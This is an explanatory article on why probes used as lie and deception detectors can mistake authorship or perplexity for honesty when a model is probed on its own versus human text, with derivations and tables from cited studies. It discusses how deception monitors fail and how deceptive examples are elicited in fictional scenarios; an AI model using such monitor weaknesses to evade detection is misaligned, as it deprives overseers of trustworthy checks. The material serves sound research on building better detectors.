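# Self-familiarity and perplexity as confounds when a language model is probed on its own text

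## Why is it a problem to probe a model on text it wrote?

A large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In doing so, it produces vectors of numbers, called activations, at every layer and every token. Researchers who want to know whether a model is lying, or whether a reply is harmful, often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the activations. The probe learns from labelled examples. If the probed model wrote most of the honest examples and people wrote most of the lies, the probe can score well by distinguishing the model's prose from other prose, without learning anything about honesty. Authorship is then a confound, a property that varies with the label in the data and that a probe can detect instead of what the label describes.

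Text by a close relative of the probed model raises the same problem. A close relative is a model that shares the probed model's base weights, training data or teacher, such as its base version or a distilled copy (a model trained to imitate another's output). Self-familiarity here means all the ways in which the probed model processes its own text, or a close relative's, differently from other text. Some work instead uses the term for a model's familiarity with a concept.

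### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what the middle layers of a network contribute. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives its general form:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single list of weights, one per entry of $h_\ell$. The probe then amounts to a direction in activation space, and a text scores higher the further it lies along that direction. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, but not the language model, to make the predictions on the labelled examples as close to correct as possible. The usual method is logistic regression. *Truth-value judgment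 in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also uses a cruder method, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and takes the difference as the direction.

The researcher must also choose which tokens the probe uses. Some probes use only the last token, while others average over all of them. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a baseline whose score is the mean of the scores at every token.

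Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the threshold above which the probe's score counts as a "yes". AUROC needs no threshold, because it is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is fully reversed. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive examples when few false alarms are allowed. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive trajectories when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns.

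If a probe scores well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information that predicts the label. That information may not be the property the probe is named after. The limits of probing were known well before anyone used it to build lie detectors, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed them for probes of linguistic properties.

### Measuring how expected a text is

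The most obvious difference between a model's own text and other text is how probable the model finds it. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, define the surprisal of a token as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in view of everything before it:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, $\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, or their average where texts differ in length. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

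$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

Take three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their log-likelihood is −2.77, the average surprisal 0.92 nats and the perplexity 2.52, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. (Basu and colleagues use powers of two where others use the exponential. The perplexity comes out the same so long as the logarithm matches.)

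Output entropy is easy to confuse with surprisal. It measures how spread out the model's prediction is before the next token arrives, whatever that token turns out to be. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compute it over all candidate tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, the entropy of its prediction is only 0.11 nats. If one of the unlikely tokens comes next, its surprisal is 4.6 nats. So a token can be surprising even where the model's prediction was confident. Surprisal equals entropy on average when the model draws the next token from its own unaltered distribution, but it may not when the text comes from elsewhere.

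All these quantities depend on the text, the model and the context. The same sentence may be nearly certain after one prompt and very unlikely after another.

### A probe that reads only the author

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. The probed model wrote 900 of the true statements and 100 of the false ones, and people wrote the rest. If the probe learns nothing about truth and answers "true" only when the model is the author, it still classifies 900 true and 900 false statements correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counted as half. In 81% of such pairs, the model wrote the true statement and a person wrote the false one, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 1% the authors are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 18%, both statements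 have the same kind of author and tie, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

| Test set (1,000 true and 1,000 false statements) | True statements by the model | False statements by the model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Author and label balanced | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Proportions reversed | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.10 |

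The usual safeguard in machine learning, testing on examples held back from training, does not help here. The held-back examples come from the same pool with the same proportions, so the probe scores 90% on them too. The failure shows up only on a test set where the author of a text does not predict its label.

The same problem can arise even if the activations also contain information about truth. Suppose they hold a cue to truth that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to who wrote the statement. The author cue then gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, and the truth cue gives 4 to 1. When the two disagree, the best possible classifier for this dataset follows the author cue. It therefore gives the same answers as a probe that ignores truth, and its accuracy on the balanced set also drops to 50%. Training can thus work as intended and still produce a probe that detects authorship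 instead of truth. If the truth cue were the stronger one, the best classifier would follow it instead, so an unbalanced dataset is a reason to doubt a probe but doesn't prove that the probe is wrong.

### Why one class so often has a different author

Datasets become unbalanced because the behaviour of interest is rare. If a model lied in one reply out of a hundred, someone would have to check 100,000 replies to find a thousand lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and note that it has been hard to get most models to deceive at all in their default assistant character. Researchers commonly address this by putting the model in a fictional scenario that invites deception. Models trained to refuse also write few harmful replies. Researchers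 therefore take the missing class from people, another model, or the same model under a different prompt.

That last source matters because text a model wrote can be either on-policy or off-policy, depending on where the model wrote it. On-policy text is text the probed model generated in the same context in which the researcher probes it. Off-policy text is text in the model's context that it did not generate there, including its own words carried over from another prompt. Off-policy text placed in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, is called a prefill.

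*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collects and builds datasets that show several of these arrangements. One probe is trained on simple statements about cities and Spanish translations. The researchers prefill both the true and the false statements in the assistant's turn, so both classes are off-policy. Another probe is trained on replies the model generates after a system prompt (an instruction at the start of the conversation) tells it to be honest or deceptive. The model writes all of these replies, but the prompt reveals the label. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same flaw in their own data, in which the model answers factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as, say, a flat-earther. The system prompt alone perfectly predicts whether the answer is true. To fix this, they put both answers under the flat-earther prompt. The prompt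 then no longer reveals the label, but authorship does, because the false answer is on-policy and the true one is prefilled.

When a model is probed on another model's text, authorship is not a confound if the same model wrote both classes. *AgentDecept* replayed trajectories by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. Gemini produced both the deceptive and the neutral test trajectories, so a probe cannot use authorship to tell them apart, although one kind may still be more probable to GLM than the other. In general, removing authorship as a clue requires a dataset in which every source contributes equally to both labels.

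### Reading and writing produce the same activations

An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no place to keep a memory of having written a text, so such a memory can't explain why a probe gives different results on the model's own text.

Generation has two phases, as *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes. The model first processes the whole prompt at once. (Engineers also call this phase "prefill", a different sense from the one above.) It then produces one token at a time, appending each to the input before computing the next. A mask restricts the computation at each position to that position and earlier ones. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves by induction that every activation at position $i$ is therefore a function only of tokens 1 to $i$. At the bottom of the network, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and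 its position. Each layer above uses only the outputs of the layer below at the same or earlier positions. Whether the model sampled a token itself or read it from a file is therefore not an input to the computation.

The cache of intermediate results that a model keeps during generation only saves time and holds no extra trace of the model having written the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this on six models by generating 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once recomputing the entire sequence at every step. The tokens were identical in all six models. Researchers routinely rely on this equivalence between cached and recomputed results. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), for example, the model first generates its answers, and a second pass over the prompt and answer then collects the activations.

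Reading and writing the same text can still produce slightly different activations, because computers round numbers. The rounding depends on how many texts the hardware processes together and on the numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) varied both across three models and 768 probes. When two runs processed the same prompt, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. During generation, 0.12 to 0.15% changed while the tokens matched, and 12.9% changed once rounding had led the model to choose different words. The paper did not compare reading with writing directly, but any rounding difference between them should be about as small as in the runs with matching tokens, far too small to explain a probe that separates authors.

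A model's activations are the same when it reads its text as when it wrote it only if the tokens and everything before them are the same, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Schouten and colleagues found that truth probes often changed their output for a sentence when an unrelated sentence, or one of random characters, came before it. The activations must also not have been modified during writing. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, add a fixed vector to a middle layer while the model writes. A later reading without that vector produces different activations, and the only remaining evidence of the vector is its effect on the choice of words. Some newer architectures also process a prompt by an approximation and generated tokens by an exact rule. *ParaTTT* (2026) reports measurable differences in perplexity between the two modes, so the activations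 can't be assumed to match in such models.

In ordinary transformers, familiarity therefore has to come from the text and its context. If a person and the model both write "Paris is in France" after the same prompt, no probe can tell the two apart. Over many sentences, however, writers differ in vocabulary, rhythm, length and how often they choose the obvious word, and the model's activations reflect these differences whoever wrote the text. The activations can also reflect how well each token fits the model's preceding prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that activations track the surprisal of the incoming token.

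### Likelihood, authorship signal and explicit self-recognition

Recognising one's own text can mean three things, which need different measurements. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the text, and anyone with access to the output probabilities can compute it without examining the model's internals. An authorship signal is information in the activations that a probe can use to tell who wrote a text. Explicit self-recognition is the model's answer when asked whether it wrote the text.

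A model's activations can separate its own text from other text even when perplexity can't. Ardoin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two and compared its summaries with the BBC's own. When they fed the model the summaries without the articles, perplexity separated the two sources no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while a linear classifier on the activations reached 0.99. The classifier may have learned the difference between machine prose and BBC house style rather than anything specific to Llama. Either kind of signal would serve as a shortcut for a truth probe trained on a similar mixture of sources.

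A model's reports about authorship are even further removed from perplexity. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B whether the opening of its answer had been prefilled, and found that the information deciding its verdict lay outside the part of the activations that tracks surprisal and entropy. Behaviour other than an explicit report is harder to interpret. If a model declines to continue a transcript in which it appears to plan world domination, it may have detected that the words are not its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it may instead simply be refusing harmful content.

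A probe uses a model's activations rather than its answers. Those activations may show which texts the model wrote even if the model cannot identify them when asked. If they do, a probe trained on data where authorship is unbalanced between the classes will use that information. Likelihood matching selects or builds examples so that both classes are equally probable to the probed model. This removes a difference in likelihood but can leave an authorship signal in place.

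## Does a model find its own text more probable than human text?

A model usually finds its own text more probable than human text, as long as the text follows the prompt that produced it. The gap can be large enough to identify the author from a single paragraph. It is smaller when the prompt is missing or the human writer is predictable, and the model finds some human text more probable than its own.

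### Where the gap comes from

Let $q$ be the distribution from which a model draws its next token, and $p$ the distribution of what human writers put in the same place. If the model draws from $q$ unaltered, the expected surprisal of its own token is the entropy of $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log q(x)] = H(q)$$

A human token comes from $p$, but the model still scores it with $q$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ splits its expected surprisal into two parts:

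$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

The first part is the variety of the human writing itself, which even a perfect predictor could not remove. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from predicting with $q$ when the text follows $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. Subtracting one expectation from the other gives the gap:

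$$\text{human} - \text{own} = H(p) - H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

The formula also holds for whole texts, with $p$ and $q$ as distributions over texts instead of tokens.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The average surprisal is then 0.80 nats per token for the model's own text and 1.12 for human text. The human writers' greater variety accounts for 0.23 nats of the 0.32-nat difference, and the divergence accounts for the other 0.09. Over 50 tokens, the difference grows to about 16 nats, so the model assigns a typical human passage a probability nearly nine million times lower than that of a typical passage of its own. The table adds a close relative and two cases that the next paragraphs explain.

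| Source of the text | Probabilities of the three tokens | Average surprisal to $q$ (nats) | Perplexity | Difference from own text over 50 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0 |
| A close relative | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 | 0.89 | 2.42 | +4 |
| Human writers | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.12 | 3.07 | +16 |
| Formulaic human writers | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.65 | −15 |
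| The model at temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.63 | −16 |

The gap is negative when the model's entropy exceeds the human entropy by more than the divergence. Formulaic writing, such as a standard contract clause, can meet that condition. In the table, the formulaic writers diverge from $q$ slightly more than the ordinary ones (0.12 nats against 0.09), yet the model assigns their text a much higher probability because they nearly always choose the model's most probable token.

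Memorised text is the extreme case. If the human class consists of one fixed passage, $H(p)$ is zero, and the gap depends only on whether the model gives that passage a lower surprisal than its own typical output. A passage that occurred many times in the training data may well have lower surprisal. This depends on the model as well as the text. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the perplexity of benchmark answers fell during reinforcement learning for a Qwen model that had probably seen them before, but not for Llama or OLMo, and not on a benchmark whose answers had not leaked into the training data.

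### Temperature, prompt and length

Models rarely draw from $q$ unaltered. The temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the result, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. If a researcher generates text at a different temperature from the standard setting of 1 but computes perplexity at 1, the entropy $H(q)$ no longer gives the average surprisal of the model's own text. In the example, that surprisal falls from 0.80 to 0.49 nats at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the gap to human text. At a temperature of 2 it is 1.09 nats, almost the human value. At very high temperatures it approaches 1.42 nats, so the model's own text becomes less probable than human text.

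Other sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, $p$. Basu and colleagues found that the surprisal of GPT-2's text rose almost in proportion to $p$, but as $k$ increased, it rose steeply at first and then hardly at all.

A model samples its text from a distribution that depends on the prompt. Without the prompt, it scores that text with a different distribution, which adds a divergence term to the surprisal of its own text too. Ardoin and colleagues could not use perplexity to distinguish Llama's news summaries from the BBC's when they withheld the articles. When they put the article and instructions before each summary, perplexity separated the models' own summaries from the human ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.997 across four models. Without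 that context, the AUROC fell to 0.32 for Ministral-3-8B, the only one of the four outside the Llama family, so it assigned a higher probability to a random BBC summary than to a random summary of its own about two-thirds of the time. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the BBC corpus. Stripping the prompts from a dataset may therefore remove or reverse the likelihood gap.

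A given gap is easier to detect in longer text. If the tokens in the three-token example were drawn independently, perplexity would separate own from human text with an AUROC of 0.61 on one token, 0.83 on ten and 0.98 on fifty. Real tokens depend on one another, and topics differ in difficulty, so a real gap of the same size would usually separate the two less cleanly. The gap per token also changes with length. Basu and colleagues found that as GPT-2's text grew longer, its perplexity on that text fell when $k$ or $p$ was low, because the model began to repeat itself, and rose when they were high.

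Summed log-likelihoods also depend on length, because every additional token lowers the sum. In the example, a model-written text that is 40% longer than the human text has the same total log-likelihood. The two classes then look matched, even though the model-written text is much more predictable to the model per token.

### Measurements on own and human text

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compares the perplexity of that model's own text with that of human text written for the same task. Three of the four datasets contain summaries or similar short answers. The fourth, SAD, contains continuations of texts such as Reddit posts and the EU's AI Act.

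| Dataset | Median ratio of own to human perplexity | Pairs in which the model's text had the lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news highlights) | 0.53 | 80% |
| XSum (one-sentence BBC summaries) | 0.91 | 54% |
| Dolly (answers based on Wikipedia) | 0.74 | 64% |
| SAD (continuations) | 0.11 | 99% |

A ratio of 0.11 is a difference of 2.2 nats per token, and a ratio of 0.91 is a difference of less than 0.1. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the model's perplexity as substantially lower on its own text in all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with XSum, where perplexity distinguishes the model's text from human text only slightly better than chance. The pattern fits the derivation. A Reddit post can be continued in many ways, so $H(p)$ is high, while a one-sentence summary leaves the writer little choice. The BBC's house style may also be regular enough, and common enough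 on the web, to be unusually predictable. That could help explain why perplexity also failed to separate the two on BBC summaries when Ardoin and colleagues left out the source articles.

Some of the more recent figures come from research on which fine-tuning data makes a model forget its other skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) credits on-policy data with reducing this forgetting. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, investigated perplexity as a possible explanation. They compared human solutions to programming and mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B Instruct's own solutions and its rewordings of the human ones. Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, made a similar comparison with two models on four kinds of prose.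 The models either wrote a text from a short description or edited a human text.

| Model that wrote and scored the text | Material | Own text | Human text reworked by the model | Human text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Programming | 1.16 | 1.69 | 4.83 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 1.34 | 2.11 | 2.45 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 3B | Film reviews | 2.93 | 8.47 | 28.02 | Chang and colleagues |
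| Llama 3 Instruct, 3B | News | 8.21 | 8.39 | 12.84 | Chang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 3B | Wikipedia | 2.56 | 6.41 | 9.71 | Chang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 3B | Scientific abstracts | 2.98 | 8.71 | 20.11 | Chang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 21.76 | 34.69 | 47.15 | Chang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | News | 23.95 | 36.18 | 23.14 | Chang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 21.67 | 33.87 | 26.10 | Chang and colleagues |
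| GPT-2 | Scientific abstracts | 24.11 | 36.07 | 44.09 | Chang and colleagues |

For both Llama models, perplexity is lowest on their own text and highest on human text for every kind of material, with reworked text in between. Wu and colleagues' figures for own text are probably lower than ordinary sampling would give, because they generated the solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only those they could verify as correct. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is less consistent. Its predictions are so spread out that it assigned slightly lower probability to its own news articles than to human ones, and the lowest probability to its edits of human news and Wikipedia articles.

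The gap varies from token to token within a text. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, only 20 to 24% of the tokens in the human solutions had a perplexity above 2.5. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a model's own output with the texts commonly used to fine-tune it, and found in those texts a distinct cluster of tokens to which the model gave a low probability although its prediction had low entropy. Each of these tokens adds a great deal to the divergence. The size of the gap may therefore be very different for a probe that averages over all tokens and for one that uses only the last.

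### Text by other models and close relatives

A model could have low perplexity on its own text merely because it finds all machine-written text predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) measured the perplexity of chatbot replies given their prompts. All six open models they examined had a lower average log-perplexity on their own replies than on other models' replies. The six models date from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they could not obtain perplexities for them.

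For newer proprietary models, some researchers have used an unrelated model as the scorer, which measures how predictable a text is in general. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), human-written personal narratives had a perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2. Rewriting by GPT-5.4 lowered it to 17.7, by Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8. Machine text isn't always more predictable, though. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested three models at making machine text sound human. Under GPT-2, one model's output had a perplexity of 9 and the other two models' output had a perplexity of about 27, compared with 23.7 for human text.

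Style can affect perplexity as much as authorship does. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), answers written to be as repetitive as possible had lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary answers. Perplexity also varies within human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that passages human annotators had marked as good answers had lower perplexity than the rest, and attributes the difference to more careful editing.

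A close relative's text is often about as probable to a model as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery paired Llama 3 8B Instruct's text with text from other models and measured the model's perplexity on each. Its own text had the lower perplexity in 46 to 56% of pairs with its base version, depending on the dataset, and in 46 and 53% of pairs with Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 88 and 71% of pairs with Claude 2. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) gave the same reasoning texts, written by Llama 3.1 70B, to four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the texts' perplexities were between 1.4 and 2.0 for all four.

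Replacing the probed model's text with text from a related model therefore does little to remove the confound if the other class is still human text. In the three-token example, 50 independent tokens from the related model differ from 50 human tokens by about 12 nats, and perplexity would separate the two with an AUROC of 0.94.

### How post-training changes the gap

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to narrow the model's predictions. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a decline in token entropy during reinforcement learning. A lower $H(q)$ widens the gap between the model's own text and human text unless the divergence falls by more.

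Suppose post-training changes $q$ into the distribution that the base model has at a temperature of 0.5. Under the tuned model, its own text has an average surprisal of 0.35 nats and human text has 1.63, so the gap grows from 0.32 nats to 1.27. The base model's text averages 0.99 nats under the tuned model, well above the tuned model's own text. But the tuned model's text averages only 0.49 nats under the base model, less than the 0.80 of the base model's own text. A model can thus assign a higher probability to a related model's text than to the text it typically writes itself.

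*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports both parts of this pattern on mathematics problems. As reinforcement learning went on, the tuned model's solutions became more probable to the base model, while the base model's original solutions, both correct and incorrect, became less probable to the tuned model. The near-equality in Ackerman and Panickssery's comparison fits the pattern less well, possibly because the base model's output was sometimes degenerate, as they note, and repetitive text has low perplexity whoever wrote it.

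### Similar likelihood, different style

Related models with similar likelihoods can still write recognisably different text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text from its words alone. Their classifier told five chatbots apart with 97.1% accuracy, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8%. Formatting may account for part of the second figure, since base models mostly write plain text. Four sizes of the tuned Qwen model were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simpler classifier identified a model's family in 80.4% of cases but the individual model in only 49.6%. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) also noted that Llama models of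 different sizes closely resemble one another in style.

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's text also picks up the teacher's style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. When they instead trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, the classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. So a student may write much like its teacher even if the two started from different base weights. These experiments did not measure the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's text.

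Temperature has the opposite effect from tuning. It changes likelihood a good deal but recognisable style very little. A classifier correctly identified which of five temperatures Llama 3.1 8B had used to produce a text 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Detectors built on likelihood

Tools for detecting machine-written text have long relied on the likelihood gap, and much of their developers' effort has gone into correcting for its noise. Any text is less probable when its topic is hard and more probable when it uses stock phrases, so a fixed perplexity threshold can misclassify a text because of its subject or phrasing. DetectGPT (Mitchell et al., 2023) compares a passage's likelihood with that of slightly reworded versions. Rewording tends to lower the likelihood of machine text consistently, because the model had already chosen probable words, while its effect on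 human text is more mixed. Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) uses two closely related models. As Ardoin and colleagues explain, it compares a text's perplexity with a second score computed from both models, which corrects for some of the variation due to the prompt and the topic.

Such corrections don't always help. Chang and colleagues tested a DetectGPT-style detector on text by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.99 on scientific abstracts but 0.49 on news, while plain log-likelihood reached 1.00 and 0.86. On GPT-2's edits of human news articles, plain log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.14, which means that in most pairs of a human article and an edited one, the human article was more probable.

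## Do activations show who wrote a text, beyond its perplexity?

Activations can separate a model's own text from human text almost perfectly, even where perplexity doesn't separate them at all. Much of that separation seems to come from general differences between machine and human writing, since probes trained on one model's text also detect text by other models. Evidence for a signal specific to the model's own text comes mainly from experiments in which models process each other's answers. The differences in those experiments are smaller and appear only in larger, post-trained models.

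### Own summaries and human summaries

The BBC experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, whose paper otherwise concerns a watermarking method, is the most direct comparison of activations with perplexity. They took 8,192 articles of at most 2,048 characters and had four models summarise each one. The prompt asked for a single sentence if possible, within a given word range and in a neutral journalistic tone, so the models had little stylistic freedom. Each model then processed its own summaries and the BBC's, and the researchers averaged its activations at one layer over all $n$ tokens:

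$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbf{A}_\ell(x_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ has the same size however long the text is. Ardoin and colleagues classified these vectors by linear discriminant analysis, which in its standard form scores a text along the direction

$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_{\text{human}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{own}}$ and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ are the average vectors of the two classes, and $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary within a class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. The classifier was trained on 80% of the summaries and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

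| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

When the prompt is present, activations add little to perplexity for identifying who wrote a text. Without the prompt, perplexity fails, as described earlier, but the activations' score drops by at most 0.013. Activations can still identify the author because they also reflect words and sentence structure, which can differ between two summaries with the same average surprisal.

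The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which learned from about 13,000 labelled summaries and could use thousands of numbers per text, while perplexity is a single score with no training. Even Ministral's perplexity AUROC of 0.32 carries some information, since a classifier that learned to reverse the score would reach 0.68. A fairer baseline for the activations would be a classifier trained on the words alone. The results for individual layers suggest it would do well. The first layer was generally the worst for the Llama models, yet its AUROC without the prompt was still about 0.97. Activations that early have combined little information from the surrounding text, so they mostly reflect which words occur.

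Topic, capitalization, punctuation and length did not explain the result. A classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from one area of news, such as technology, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every other area. When Ardoin and colleagues converted the summaries to lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. These controls don't remove differences in word choice or sentence structure, and every human summary came from the BBC.

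### Machine style and the model's own style

The experiment compares each model only with human writers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise machine prose in general. Ardoin and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They kept each model's trained classifier and still took activations from that model, but replaced its own summaries with another model's. The table gives the classification accuracy.

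| Model that supplied the activations and training text | Ministral-3-8B's text | Llama-3.1-8B's text | Llama-3.2-3B's text | Llama-3.2-1B's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.9% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 97.7% |

All three Llama classifiers were slightly more accurate on Ministral's summaries than on those of the Llama model each was trained on. This suggests that they detect machine summaries in general rather than Llama's own text. Ministral's classifier transferred less well, which Ardoin and colleagues take as evidence that the traces are partly specific to each model, but length may also be a reason. Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens, compared with 27 to 31 for the Llama models and 26 for the BBC. If the classifiers relied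 partly on length, Ministral's would miss some of the shorter Llama summaries, and the Llama classifiers would easily detect Ministral's longer ones.

A model's activations can also separate machine text from human text when the model wrote neither. In *RepreGuard* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to process pairs of texts, one by a human and the other by ChatGPT, Claude-instant, Google's PaLM or Llama-2-70B. The average activations for human and machine texts were similar for roughly the first 20 tokens and in the first 11 layers, then diverged. Chen and colleagues built a detector by subtracting the activations of each human text from those of its machine counterpart and using principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences at every layer. They then scored new texts by how far their activations lay along these directions.

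Trained on 512 pairs containing ChatGPT's text, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998 on other text by ChatGPT, 0.996 on text by Llama-2-70B, 0.887 on PaLM and 0.850 on Claude-instant. Llama-2-70B is the only close relative of the model that supplied the activations, but its text was no easier to detect than ChatGPT's. The detector also did not depend on post-training. Averaged over different training sets, its AUROC was 0.947 with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.936 with the instruction-tuned version. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, however, it was no better than chance.

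Chen and colleagues also tested text whose likelihood the sampling method had changed. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of words the model has already used, so the text contains more words that are improbable under the unaltered model. On sampled text from chat models, the penalty reduced the AUROC of Binoculars, the likelihood-based detector described earlier, from 0.99 to 0.78, while the activation-based detector fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. But Binoculars did better on sampled text from models without chat training and with no penalty, reaching 0.88 compared with 0.73 for the activation-based detector.

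The signal does not depend on averaging over a whole text. Chen and colleagues got their best results with a direction estimated from only the last 10% of tokens. The same word tended to score higher in machine text than in human text, because its activation also reflects the preceding words. So a truth probe that uses only the final token can still detect the author.

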